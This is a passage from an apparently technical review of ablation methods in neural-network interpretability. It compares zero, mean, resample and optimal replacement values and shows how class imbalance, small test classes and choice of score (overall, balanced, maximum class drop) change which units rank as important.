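That circuit performs indirect object identification, a task in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". Li and Janson silenced each attention head and each MLP block (a layer of ordinary neurons between the attention layers) of GPT-2 small with several replacement values. For comparison, they used a counterfactual value, the component's output on the same sentence with different names. They consider this the best of the earlier methods because only the names change.

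| Replacement | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with the counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, most of the damage from zero, mean or resample ablation was disruption in Li and Janson's sense. Zero ablation ranked the components quite differently from the counterfactual method, while optimal ablation's ranking was the closest to the counterfactual one. The counterfactual ranking is also imperfect, because a sentence with new names keeps most of the original's words, so the replacement can carry over some information that an ablation should remove.

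Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared constants on a larger scale. They silenced randomly chosen attention neurons (the individual numbers inside attention heads) in two language models that predict the next word, OPT and Mistral, in RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, and in an image classifier, ViT. Besides zero and the mean they tried the neuron's most frequent value, which they call peak ablation. Their resampled values came from random characters or random pixels. This is the percentage of right answers with half of the attention neurons silenced:

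| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resample | 26.0 | 27.0 | 18.6 | 39.3 |

Each column silences the same share of neurons, so the large gap between resampling and the constants comes from the disruption the replacement values cause. The three constants are within four points of one another, and none is best everywhere. When Pochinkov and colleagues silenced 90% of RoBERTa's attention neurons, zero did best at 11.2%, against 10.5% for the mean and 6.4% for the peak. Resampling used random characters, which are unlike any real text, so it looks worse than it would with ordinary sentences. The experiment also silenced random groups of neurons, so it measures the size of the disruption but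 not which neurons would change places in a ranking.

### Rankings and circuits that changed

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied whether the kind of corruption changes the results of denoising. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted the subject either by adding random noise to the numbers that represent its words or by swapping in a similar subject, such as the Colosseum. They then restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the recovery peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with an earlier claim that the model recalls facts in its early-middle layers. With a swapped subject, the peak was barely visible. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as the peak with a swapped subject.

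Zhang and Nanda ran the same comparison on the names task in GPT-2 small, restoring one attention head at a time, and found that noise and name swaps picked out different heads as important. With noise, one head even appeared to harm the model, although earlier work had shown that it helps by signalling that a name occurs twice. They traced part of the problem to the heads that copy the answer to the output. On normal sentences, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name, but after noise they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that influence where the copying heads attend brought performance back fully after a name swap (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery) but only about halfway after noise (0.49), so the noise had evidently damaged more than the information it was meant to remove.

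Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that the results with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic problems in another model, the swapped input gave the sharper peak. Li and Janson later repeated the factual-recall experiment with an optimised constant in place of the subject. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 then recovered 42.6% of the lost performance, while the highest peak with noise was 20.2%. In layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant, because noise had made many unimportant layers look slightly important.

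The replacement value can also change how good a whole circuit looks. Researchers test a circuit by replacing everything outside it and checking whether the model still does the task. The team that found the names circuit by hand reported that it recovered 87% of the model's performance under mean ablation. Miller and colleagues got systematically lower scores with resampling. Li and Janson compared the hand-made circuit with circuits from an automatic search. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, the search found smaller circuits with 84–85% less error. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error. This last result needs some caution because Li and Janson trained the constants and the circuit together, and constants tuned to a task may supply a little of what the circuit lacks.

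In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), removing the identified components gave results within seven points of each other whether they were replaced with zero, mean or resampled values. The choice mattered more when only those components were kept and everything else was replaced. The model's prediction was then preserved in 33% of cases with zero and in 3% with resampling. Zero looks better for a reason unrelated to the circuit. Most of what the model writes at a position pushes away from the predicted word, and setting it all to zero removes that opposition.

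The replacement value also affects how well a ranking finds particular kinds of units. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used single ablations to look for GPT-2 small's backup heads, which matter little until another head is removed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, zero ablation scored 0.603, resampling 0.691 and mean ablation 0.753. Methods that estimate ablation effects without running every ablation are similarly sensitive to the value. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that strong gradient-based methods did much worse when the test replaced activations with zero instead of values from another input.

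### Comparisons in which the choice mattered little

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* ran its experiments with zero ablation, then repeated them with mean ablation. Across five models and six tasks, the accuracy drops from silencing circuits of heads and MLP blocks correlated at 0.97 between the two methods. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.80 for the two ways of selecting the neurons. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) silenced the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 40.6 points with zero and 36.3 with the mean. Silencing five random heads lowered accuracy by about 6 points, so the four-point difference between methods was too small to change which set of heads ranked higher.

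*Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small on factual recall, and the same group came first under zero, mean and swapped values. That group was the first layer's MLP block, which has a large influence on GPT-2's output on any task, so the agreement on first place is less informative than it seems. The sizes of the effects still varied with the method, as expected if the usual ablations are uncalibrated doses on a single scale, which *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues they are.

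These studies mostly silenced large groups or the strongest components, whose effects are large enough to persist when the method changes. Results are more likely to differ between methods for single units with moderate effects, and in tests that replace most of the network at once. A researcher who wants to publish a ranking of single units can compute it with two replacement values and trust the order of the units that rank the same in both.

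### When zero is a fair replacement

Zero is easiest to justify as a replacement when a unit's resting value is at or near zero. If a ReLU unit is silent on most images, for instance, the later layers have received its zero throughout training, so setting the unit to zero puts the network in a state it is often in anyway. Using zero also requires no reference data, so there is no need to choose which classes to average over. Pochinkov and colleagues found that the activations of most attention neurons are roughly symmetric around zero, although these neurons have no ReLU. This probably explains why zero and the mean gave such similar results in their experiments. A minority were centred elsewhere, and one had two peaks, neither at zero.

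*Thinking Sparks!* gives a different reason for using zero. It tests what a reasoning model can still do with a group of heads completely off, and using the mean would have left part of each head's output in place. The paper accepts that the mean is often better for studying one narrow task with well-matched inputs.

The constructed unit from the two-class example fails the condition. It outputs 1 on the common class and 0 on the rare one, so zero ablation signals the rare class on every input and lowers accuracy by 90 points. A unit with these outputs reversed carries the same information, but zero ablation lowers accuracy by only 10 points. Mean ablation lowers it by 10 points for either unit.

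A unit can also affect a network's output when its activity is low. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set every channel (the output of one filter) of the image network ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time. For the average channel, the half of the images that activated it less accounted for about 23% of the total effect, counting improvements as well as losses. In the first layer, the share was about 45%.

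For the digit network, counting how many of the 10,000 test images leave unit 12 at zero would help interpret its 44.5-point drop, and takes one forward pass per image. If the unit is silent on most of them, the drop is probably close to what losing its information alone would cause. If it is active on most of them, some of the drop comes from disruption. Reducing the drop to 11.1% of its size, the median share for zero ablation in Li and Janson's comparison, would leave 4.9 points, still more than unit 6's drop. However, their figure measures a different kind of damage in a different network.

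## Unequal class sizes in test data and training data

Class sizes affect both the average that may replace a silenced unit's output and the score that researchers compute after the ablation. They therefore also affect the second premise behind ranking unit 12 above unit 6, which is that the score weights damage as the question requires. Many datasets have far less even class sizes than the digit images, and with these the choice of score can decide which unit ranks first.

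### How class size enters the overall drop

Suppose a test set has $N$ images in $C$ classes, with $n_c$ images in class $c$. Write $A_c$ for the intact network's accuracy on class $c$ and $A_{c,-u}$ for its accuracy on that class with unit $u$ silenced. The class accuracy drop is then $d_c = A_c - A_{c,-u}$. The intact network gets $n_c A_c$ images of class $c$ right, so adding these up and dividing by $N$ gives its overall accuracy:

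$$A = \sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{N} A_c$$

The same sum with $A_{c,-u}$ gives the accuracy after the ablation. Subtracting one from the other gives the overall drop:

$$\Delta_u = \sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{N}\, d_c$$

The overall drop is therefore the sum of the class accuracy drops, each weighted by that class's share of the test set. The balanced drop gives every class the same weight:

$$B_u = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} d_c$$

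If all classes are the same size, every share is $1/C$ and the two scores are identical. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) note in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that this holds for both of their test sets. ImageNet has 50 test images for each of its 1,000 object classes, and Places has 200 for each of its 365 scene classes.

With unequal classes, the gap between the scores is

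$$\Delta_u - B_u = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(n_c, d_c)}{\bar{n}},$$

where $\bar{n} = N/C$ is the average class size and the covariance measures whether larger classes tend to have larger drops. The overall drop is higher than the balanced drop for a unit that mostly serves large classes, and lower for a unit that mostly serves small ones. The two can coincide for a particular unit by luck, but they agree for every possible unit only when the classes are equal.

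Even when classes are equal in size, overall accuracy can hide a large loss in one class, as unit 19 of the digit network showed. With hundreds of classes, each one has even less weight. Zhou and colleagues silenced a unit that responds to beds in AlexNet, an image network they had trained on the 365 classes of Places. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, while accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Those two classes contribute 38/365, or 0.10 points, about half of the overall drop. Silencing another unit, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, which can account for a drop of only 0.14 points in overall accuracy. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, silencing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no unit lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

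Zhou and colleagues therefore also report the maximum class drop, $M_u = \max_c d_c$. They used it in a dispute about whether units that respond mainly to one class matter, but it is useful for any unit.

### Three units and three winners

A test set might have three classes of 900, 90 and 10 images. Silencing unit A lowers accuracy by 4 points on the largest class and has no effect on the others. Silencing unit B lowers it by 50 points on the smallest class, and silencing unit C lowers it by 30 points on each of the two smaller classes.

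| Unit | Drop, 900 images | Drop, 90 images | Drop, 10 images | Overall drop | Balanced drop | Maximum class drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 16.7 | 50 |
| C | 0 | 30 | 30 | 3.0 | 20.0 | 30 |

Unit A has the largest overall drop, unit C the largest balanced drop and unit B the largest maximum class drop. The overall drop depends only on how many more images the network gets wrong, which is 36 without A, 30 without C (27 in the second class and 3 in the third) and 5 without B.

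The overall drop measures how many more mistakes the network would make on images with the same class mix as the test set. It is the right measure for someone who wants to delete a unit from a working system and keep the error rate low, provided the images the system meets have that mix. If they don't, the expected class shares should replace $n_c/N$. For example, if the three classes make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the images the system will meet, the overall drops become 2.4 for A, 5 for B and 12 for C, and A moves from first place to last.

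The balanced drop averages the loss across classes, giving each class equal weight. It suits a researcher who wants to know which units the network uses to tell classes apart, since the number of test images in a class often reflects how the data was collected. However, a mistake on one of the 10 images in the smaller class counts 90 times as much as a mistake on one of the 900 in the larger class.

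The maximum class drop shows whether any class depends heavily on the unit. It is useful for finding specialised units, or when failure on any one class would be serious, as in diagnosis. It does not reflect how many classes are affected, so a unit whose ablation causes a 50-point drop in one class ranks above a unit whose ablation causes a 45-point drop in each of twenty classes.

Researchers have also built class weights into importance scores that don't involve ablation. In *Long-Tailed Data Classification by Increasing and Decreasing Neurons During Training*, Sakai and Hotta (2025) add and remove neurons while a network learns, and rank them by how strongly the network's error responds to each neuron's weights. They assign each image the weight $N_{\max}/N_c$, where $N_{\max}$ is the size of the largest class. In the example the weights would be 1, 10 and 90, giving each class a total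 weight of 900, as in the balanced drop. However, their method adds the weights of all the images in a training batch into one weight for the whole batch, so a common image also counts for more when it shares a batch with a rare one.

All three scores hide part of the effect when an ablation helps one class and harms another. Suppose the intact network mistakes 9 of the 900 common images for the rare class because of unit B. Silencing B corrects those 9 images but makes the network misclassify 5 of the 10 rare ones, all of which it had classified correctly. Overall accuracy rises by 0.4 points, so someone ranking units by overall drop would conclude that the network is better off without B. The balanced drop is 16.3 points and the maximum drop is still 50, but neither shows that accuracy on the common class improved. Reporting the drop for every class avoids this, at least when there are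 few enough classes to read.

### Chance in small classes

A 50-point drop on 10 images means five answers changed. Rerunning the ablation would change the same five, so the uncertainty comes from the choice of images. Another 10 images of the same class might have given a drop of 20 points or 70.

The standard error measures how much an accuracy typically varies from one random sample of images to another. For a class with true accuracy $p$ and $n$ test images it is

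$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 80% accuracy, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.16/900}$, or 1.3 points, with 900 images, 4.2 points with 90, and 12.6 points with 10. With 10 images, accuracy on the smallest class can also change only in steps of 10 points.

This matters most for the maximum class drop, because the maximum picks out whichever class happened to fluctuate most. Suppose that silencing any one of a layer's 256 units turns a random 2% of images in every class from right to wrong and corrects none. Every unit then has a true effect of 2 points in each class. In the 10-image class, the chance that at least one image goes wrong is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or 18%. About 47 of the 256 units will therefore show a maximum class drop of 10 points or more, and about four will show 20 or more. In the 900-image class, a 10-point drop would require 90 wrong images where the expected number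 is 18, which practically never happens. The units at the top of the ranking would seem to specialise in the rare class, but they would differ from the others only by chance.

Having many classes, like having small classes, makes it more likely that some class will show a large drop by chance. Suppose an ablation has no systematic effect on any ImageNet class but disturbs images near the boundary between two answers, so that each image has a 4% chance of going from right to wrong and a 4% chance of going from wrong to right. With 50 images per class, a 10-point drop is a net loss of five images. The chance of a drop at least that large is about 1.3% in any one class, so about 13 of the 1,000 classes would show one. In Places, with 200 images per class, the same drop needs a net loss of 20 images, which is five standard errors from zero.

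If an ablation disturbs 4% of images, as assumed here, chance is unlikely to explain the results that Zhou and colleagues obtained on Places. The waterfall unit's 50-point drop is 100 images out of 200, and the bed unit's 23-point drop is 46. On ImageNet, a maximum drop of 10 points would mean little by itself. An ablation that disturbed more than 4% of images would produce larger drops by chance on Places too.

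### Paired images, intervals and held-out selection

The first remedy costs nothing, because the data already allow it. Someone who compares the two accuracies as if they came from different sets of images will overestimate the noise in the drop. Both networks classified the same images, and most of the answers didn't change. Only the images whose result changed carry information about the ablation. If the ablation loses $l$ images of a class and gains $g$, then

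$$d_c = \frac{l-g}{n_c}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(d_c) = \frac{1}{n_c}\sqrt{\,l + g - \frac{(l-g)^2}{n_c}\,}.$$

Suppose 20 of the 900 common images go from right to wrong and 11 go from wrong to right. Accuracy on these images drops by 1.0 point, with a standard error of 0.6. With two separate samples of 900 images, the standard error would be 1.9, and a drop of 1.0 would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

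The same counts can be used to test whether silencing a unit does more than disturb images at random. If it didn't, each changed image would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. All five changed images for unit B are losses, which would happen by chance with a probability of 1 in 32. That looks fairly convincing for a single unit chosen beforehand. But if 256 units each changed five answers in that class at random, about eight would show the full 50-point drop.

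Intervals in the table show how uncertain the drops are. The usual exact method gives a 95% interval of 19 to 81 points for unit B's drop, which is based on 5 images out of 10. None of the three winners in the example is secure on this test set. B's interval includes 30, the maximum class drop of unit C. C's lead over B on the balanced drop is 3.3 points, and the standard error of that difference is at least 4.5. A's lead over C on the overall drop is 0.6 points, which is also smaller than its standard error of 0.8. Noise affects the balanced drop more than the overall drop because the balanced drop gives the noisiest class as much weight as the others. If accuracy is 80% in every class, the standard error on this test set is 4.5 points for balanced accuracy and 1.3 for overall accuracy.

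Held-out selection corrects for having searched many units and classes for the largest drop, which intervals alone don't do. The researcher randomly splits each class's images in half, uses the first half to find the unit and class with the largest drop, and then measures that drop on the second half. In the imaginary layer where removing any unit lowers accuracy by 2 points, the selected unit's drop would be large on the first half but about 2 points on average on the second, as for any other unit. Splitting 10 images leaves five in each half, which is too few to measure much, and the only remedy is more test images. A standard error of 2 points at 80% accuracy requires 400 images per class.

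Another safeguard is to run the same search where there is nothing specialised to find. Zhou and colleagues did something close to this by randomly rotating the space of a layer's outputs. This gave them as many directions as there were units, each a mixture of all the units, and they silenced these directions one at a time. Chance affects the largest class drop for a mixture just as it does for a unit, since the test images are the same. Silencing single units still produced clearly larger maximum class drops, so the specialisation in their networks does not come only from taking a maximum over 365 or 1,000 classes.

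### What a network learns from rare classes

Adding test images reduces the noise but does not remove all the differences between common and rare classes. Networks usually learn from data with the same unequal mix, which changes their weights. An experimenter can isolate this effect by training on unequal classes and testing on equal ones.

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images per class. The image network ResNet-32, trained on the full training set, reaches an average class accuracy of 92.65%. When the training set is cut so that class sizes fall step by step from 5,000 images in the largest class to 50 in the smallest, the same network reaches only 72.56% on the same test images. It still classifies almost all its training images correctly, including those from rare classes, so the failures come from new images of rare classes.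 The drop is too large to be noise, because with 1,000 test images per class the standard error of a class accuracy is at most 1.6 points.

The network's last hidden layer has 64 units, so the score of a class is a sum of 64 products, each a unit's activation times that class's weight for the unit. These products reveal how many units a decision rests on:

- In the network that learned from unequal classes, the two largest products were enough to beat the runner-up class on more than 90% of the training images in the four rarest classes. Common classes usually needed more.
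- The largest product averaged 8.3 in the four rarest classes and 2.6 in the other six. In the network that learned from equal classes it was between 1.5 and 3.4 for every class.
- In five classes of the unequal network, a single product supplied over 35% of the score. With equal training classes, no product supplied more than 26%.
- The two rarest classes had four and five units, respectively, that ranked among the most important in over 90% of their images. In the commonest class no unit did so in more than 67%.

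Images of a rare class mostly rely on the same few units, while images of a common class rely on a more varied set. This may be because 50 photographs of a thing show it in fewer ways than 5,000 do.

Setting a last-layer unit to zero subtracts the product of its activation and its weight for each class from that class's score. For a rare class, this can remove more than a third of the score, with few other units to make up for it. Rare classes should therefore suffer larger drops, concentrated on a few units, even with an unlimited number of test images. The ablations still have to be run, because a unit that contributes a lot to the right class may also contribute to its closest rival, and removing it then affects the answer less than its share of the right class's score suggests.

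Some classes are harder than others for reasons unrelated to rarity, and reversing the order of class sizes in CIFAR-10 helps check for this. When the formerly common classes become the rare ones, at one twentieth of the size, they have the larger gap between training and test accuracy. Retraining only the last set of weights on all the original images raises the average class accuracy to about 78–80%, well short of 92.65%. The earlier layers must therefore have learned poorer features, which reweighting at the end can't fix. Networks trained on unequal sets of house numbers and of faces also rely on narrower features for their rare classes.

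### Pruning and rare classes

Most of the evidence about how much accuracy rare classes lose comes from pruning, in which engineers delete weights to make a network smaller and reduce the compute it needs. In both pruning and ablation, researchers set weights to zero and compare accuracy before and after. But pruning deletes a large share of the weights at once, usually scattered over all the units, and a rule determines which ones, often the smallest. The share of weights deleted is called the sparsity.

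Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, pruned the image network ResNet-50 while training it on ImageNet. They trained 30 networks from different random starts at each level of sparsity. For each class, they subtracted each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class, then used a standard statistical test to compare these differences between the 30 pruned networks and the 30 intact ones.

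| Sparsity | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 |

At 90% sparsity the network has lost only about 4 points overall, but 637 of the 1,000 classes have moved significantly more or less than the average. Some of those classes gained relative to the average, but the average loss was far larger than the average gain, so the damage was concentrated. The 68 classes at 30% sparsity are much weaker evidence. With a 5% significance threshold, about 50 of 1,000 classes would count as significant by chance even if pruning affected all of them alike.

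Repeating the training 30 times averages out the effect of the random start, which a larger test set would not do. The choice of test images can still skew the results, because all 30 networks were tested on the same 50 images of each class. If a class's 50 images are unusually hard, the class may appear vulnerable in all 30 networks.

The test classes in ImageNet are equal in size, so these results don't show that rare classes lose more accuracy. Hooker and colleagues looked at the individual images on which the typical pruned and intact networks disagreed, about 10% of the test set at 90% sparsity. Intact networks classified only 39.8% of these images correctly, compared with 76.8% of the whole set. In a study with 85 people, 44% of a sample of these images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the other images. So for this dataset,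 difficulty explains the disagreements at least as well as rarity does. In a set of face photographs, though, uncommon attributes were more frequent among the images on which the networks disagreed.

Medical images test the effect of rarity more directly. In *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained 30 networks on each of two collections of chest X-rays, one with 112,120 images and the other with 257,018. Some findings had fewer than 100 training images and others more than 70,000. The researchers then deleted the smallest weights without further training. Average performance did not fall significantly until 65% of the weights were deleted for the first collection and 60% for the second.

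They then recorded, for each disease, the sparsity at which its score had fallen by a fifth. Rarer diseases reached that point at lower sparsity, with a rank correlation between frequency and sparsity of 0.61 in one collection and 0.93 in the other. Rarer diseases also lost more at 95% sparsity, with a correlation of 0.75 in both collections. Diseases that often occur together degraded in similar ways even when one was much rarer, which suggests that a rare disease can benefit from features the network learned for a common one.

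Holste and colleagues had tested only one way of choosing which weights to remove. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) compared four in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, using the smaller X-ray collection and photographs of skin lesions, with two network designs and three training runs each. Two of the methods removed weights from a trained network, one taking the smallest and the other a random selection. The other two removed weights before training, one based on how strongly they affect the error and the other on how well they preserve the training signal. Under all four methods, rarer classes generally lost more performance and lost it earlier, although individual classes departed from the trend.

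Of these results, the one for random deletion is the most informative about ablation. Deleting the smallest weights might harm rare classes only because the network learned them from few images and gave them small weights. Random deletion avoids this problem because it ignores the size of the weights. However, it also degraded common classes quickly, so the contrast between rare and common classes was less clear under random deletion than the overall trend suggests.

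Khalid and colleagues hypothesise that a network learns many overlapping features for a common disease because it sees that disease so often, while it recognises a rare one through a few. This fits the CIFAR-10 results well, but testing it would require counting the features for each disease, which they didn't do.

Part of the link between rarity and damage in both medical studies also comes from the measure they use, average precision. It is high when the images that the network rates most likely to show a disease do show it. A network that guesses at random scores about the share of images with the disease. In the X-ray test set that Khalid and colleagues used, 8,015 of 21,081 images have no finding and only 55 show calcium deposits in the aorta, so random guessing would score about 0.38 on the first label and 0.003 on the second. If the intact network scored 0.6 on both and pruning reduced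 it to guessing, the common label would lose 37% of its score and the rare one more than 99%. The measure probably doesn't explain most of the link, because random guessing scores close to zero on all but the most common labels, and the trend also holds among these rarer labels. With only 55 images, the curve for calcium deposits is unreliable.

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a mathematical reason for expecting small groups to be more sensitive. Their result concerns the gradient, a list of numbers that describes how fast a group's average error changes as each weight changes. Training stops improving when the average error over all images can fall no further. At that point the gradients of the groups, weighted by their sizes, cancel out. For two groups $a$ and $b$ with $n_a$ and $n_b$ training images,

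$$n_a\, g_a + n_b\, g_b = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lVert g_b \rVert = \frac{n_a}{n_b}\,\lVert g_a \rVert .$$

If group $a$ has nine times as many images, the gradient of group $b$ is nine times as large. They then bound the rise in a group's error, $R(a)$, when pruning changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\bar\theta$:

$$R(a) \;\le\; \lVert g_a \rVert\,\lVert \bar\theta - \theta \rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_a \lVert \bar\theta - \theta \rVert^2 + \dots$$

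Here $\lambda_a$ measures how sharply the group's error curves upwards around the trained weights. A larger gradient raises the upper bound on the damage. In the paper's experiments with face photographs, as pruning increased, accuracy held steady or improved for the largest group (42% of the images) but fell drastically for the smallest (7%).

The bound also applies to ablation, since setting a unit's incoming weights to zero, as Meyes and colleagues did, is a change from $\theta$ to $\bar\theta$. However, it is only an upper bound. In the two-group case the gradients point in opposite directions, so a small change in the weights that harms one group helps the other. The first term therefore explains why the small group's error changes more, but not whether it rises or falls. The gradients are also close to zero in a network that fits its training data almost perfectly, as the CIFAR-10 network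 did, so most of the difference there would have to come from the second term.

Pruning shows that overall accuracy can hide severe damage to particular classes, and that a network trained on unequal data tends to lose accuracy on rare classes first. These findings do not identify important units, because deleting 90% of the weights affects nearly every unit at once, and a class whose accuracy collapses may not depend on any single unit. Hooker and colleagues also kept training their networks while pruning them, so their results describe what a sparse network can learn rather than what a trained network loses. The two methods that delete weights from a finished network come closer to ablation.

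To test whether single units matter more to rare classes, a researcher could train several networks, each on data in which a different class is rare. They would then silence each unit in turn and measure how much accuracy drops for each class on a large test set with equal class sizes. If large drops follow whichever class is rare, rarity causes them. Units in separately trained networks don't correspond, so the researcher would have to compare the distributions of drops for each class rather than individual units.

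### Rare concepts in tests of neuron explanations

Unequal frequencies cause similar trouble when researchers check a description of what a unit responds to. For example, they may describe a neuron as responding to dogs, then score how well its activity matches the presence of a dog in each image. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 such scores with two checks. One randomly removed half of the correct labels, making the description too narrow. The other added wrong labels until the number of labels doubled, making it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, the F1-score and intersection over union.

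They traced most of the failures to rare concepts. On neurons that were active for more than 10% of the inputs, nearly every score could detect a description that was too broad, but on rarely active neurons many could not. The arithmetic is easy to follow for a neuron that is active on exactly the images with a certain concept. If the description covers twice as many images as it should, the scores are as follows, where 1 is a perfect match:

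| Share of images with the concept | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1-score | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Accuracy counts an image as correct when the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent, which is the case for nearly all images if the concept is rare. The F1-score and intersection over union leave these images out, so they don't depend on how rare the concept is. The choice of inputs can also affect how a measure performs. Correlation passed both checks on randomly chosen inputs, but it failed the second when half of the inputs were those that activated the neuron most.

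Balanced accuracy did no better than plain accuracy at detecting descriptions that are too broad, even though it gives both classes equal weight by averaging the accuracy on images with the activity and the accuracy on images without it. The wrongly labelled images are few compared with the huge group they belong to, so they hardly lower that group's accuracy.

The balanced drop has the same weakness. Suppose the intact network in the three-class example recognises 8 of the 10 rare images and never gives the rare answer for any other image. After an ablation it still recognises those 8, but it also gives the rare answer for 9 of the 900 common images. The common class loses 1 point of accuracy and the other classes lose none, so the overall drop is 0.9 points, the balanced drop 0.3 and the maximum class drop 1. But the share of the network's rare answers that are right falls from 8 of 8 to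 8 of 17. A researcher who cares about false alarms, as a doctor would, should also measure how far the ablation lowers each class's precision, which is how often the network is right when it names that class.

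## Whether class-selective units matter more

In 2018 two groups of researchers silenced units in image networks. Their measurements largely agree, but their conclusions seemed to conflict, mostly because they used different scores. One group found that units responding mainly to one class matter no more than other units, and perhaps less. The other found that such units matter a great deal to a few classes.

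### The selectivity index

Neuroscientists have long described a neuron by the stimulus to which it responds most strongly. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a common neuroscience measure to artificial networks. They computed a unit's average activation on the test images of each class. With $\mu_{max}$ for the highest of these averages and $\mu_{-max}$ for the average over all the other classes, the class selectivity index is

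$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}.$$

ReLU activations are never negative, so the index lies between 0 and 1. A unit with the same average activation for every class scores 0, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1.

The index is a ratio, so it does not measure how strongly a unit responds. A unit that averages 9 on bedrooms and 1 on everything else scores 0.8, and so does a unit that averages 0.09 and 0.01. Setting the second unit to zero would change the next layer's input far less, unless that unit's outgoing weights were much larger.

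A high index also doesn't mean that a unit serves a single class. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than 100 dog breeds. If a unit responded equally to 100 breeds and to nothing else, its $\mu_{-max}$ would be 99/999 of its highest average, giving an index of 0.82. Conversely, Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low index. They therefore repeated their experiments with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about class across all the classes, and got similar results.

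### Selectivity and the overall damage

Morcos and colleagues wanted to know why some networks do well on new images while others only memorise their training set. They trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising, and then silenced units one after another in random order. These networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. They also trained 200 networks on the same correctly labelled images, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the images and the size of the training steps. The five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. If good networks rely less on any single unit, units devoted to one class might be a weakness.

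To find out, they measured selectivity and ablation damage in a network with two hidden layers for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They set one unit or filter at a time to zero and recorded the change in test loss, the average prediction error over all test images. They chose zero because replacing a filter's output with its mean had done more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks.

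In their digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from silencing it was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so silencing more selective filters tended to do less damage. In ResNet-50, silencing highly selective filters was no more harmful than silencing unselective ones.

Depth explains some of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network. Units in later layers tend to be more selective, and ablating them tends to do less damage, so the correlation across all layers could be negative even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues computed the correlation layer by layer, they found that early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship and later layers showed none.

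They concluded that class selectivity is a poor predictor of a unit's importance and might even harm a network, and warned that explaining a network through its most selective units could be misleading. But they tested selectivity only for whole classes, and left open whether the result holds for units that respond to a feature such as a texture or a wheel.

*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, asks the obvious next question: if selectivity doesn't predict a unit's importance, what does?

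### The same ablations scored class by class

Zhou and colleagues ablated single units in AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet and Places, and measured the accuracy drop for each class separately. They confirmed the earlier finding for the overall drop. In AlexNet trained on Places, ablating more selective units reduced overall accuracy slightly less. But ablating more selective units caused a larger maximum class drop, which is the accuracy drop for the worst-affected class.

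The results for the bed unit support both sides. Silencing it lowered accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms, but lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%. The test classes in Places are equal in size, so class size does not explain the difference. The overall drop is small because it is averaged over 365 classes, few of which have much to do with beds.

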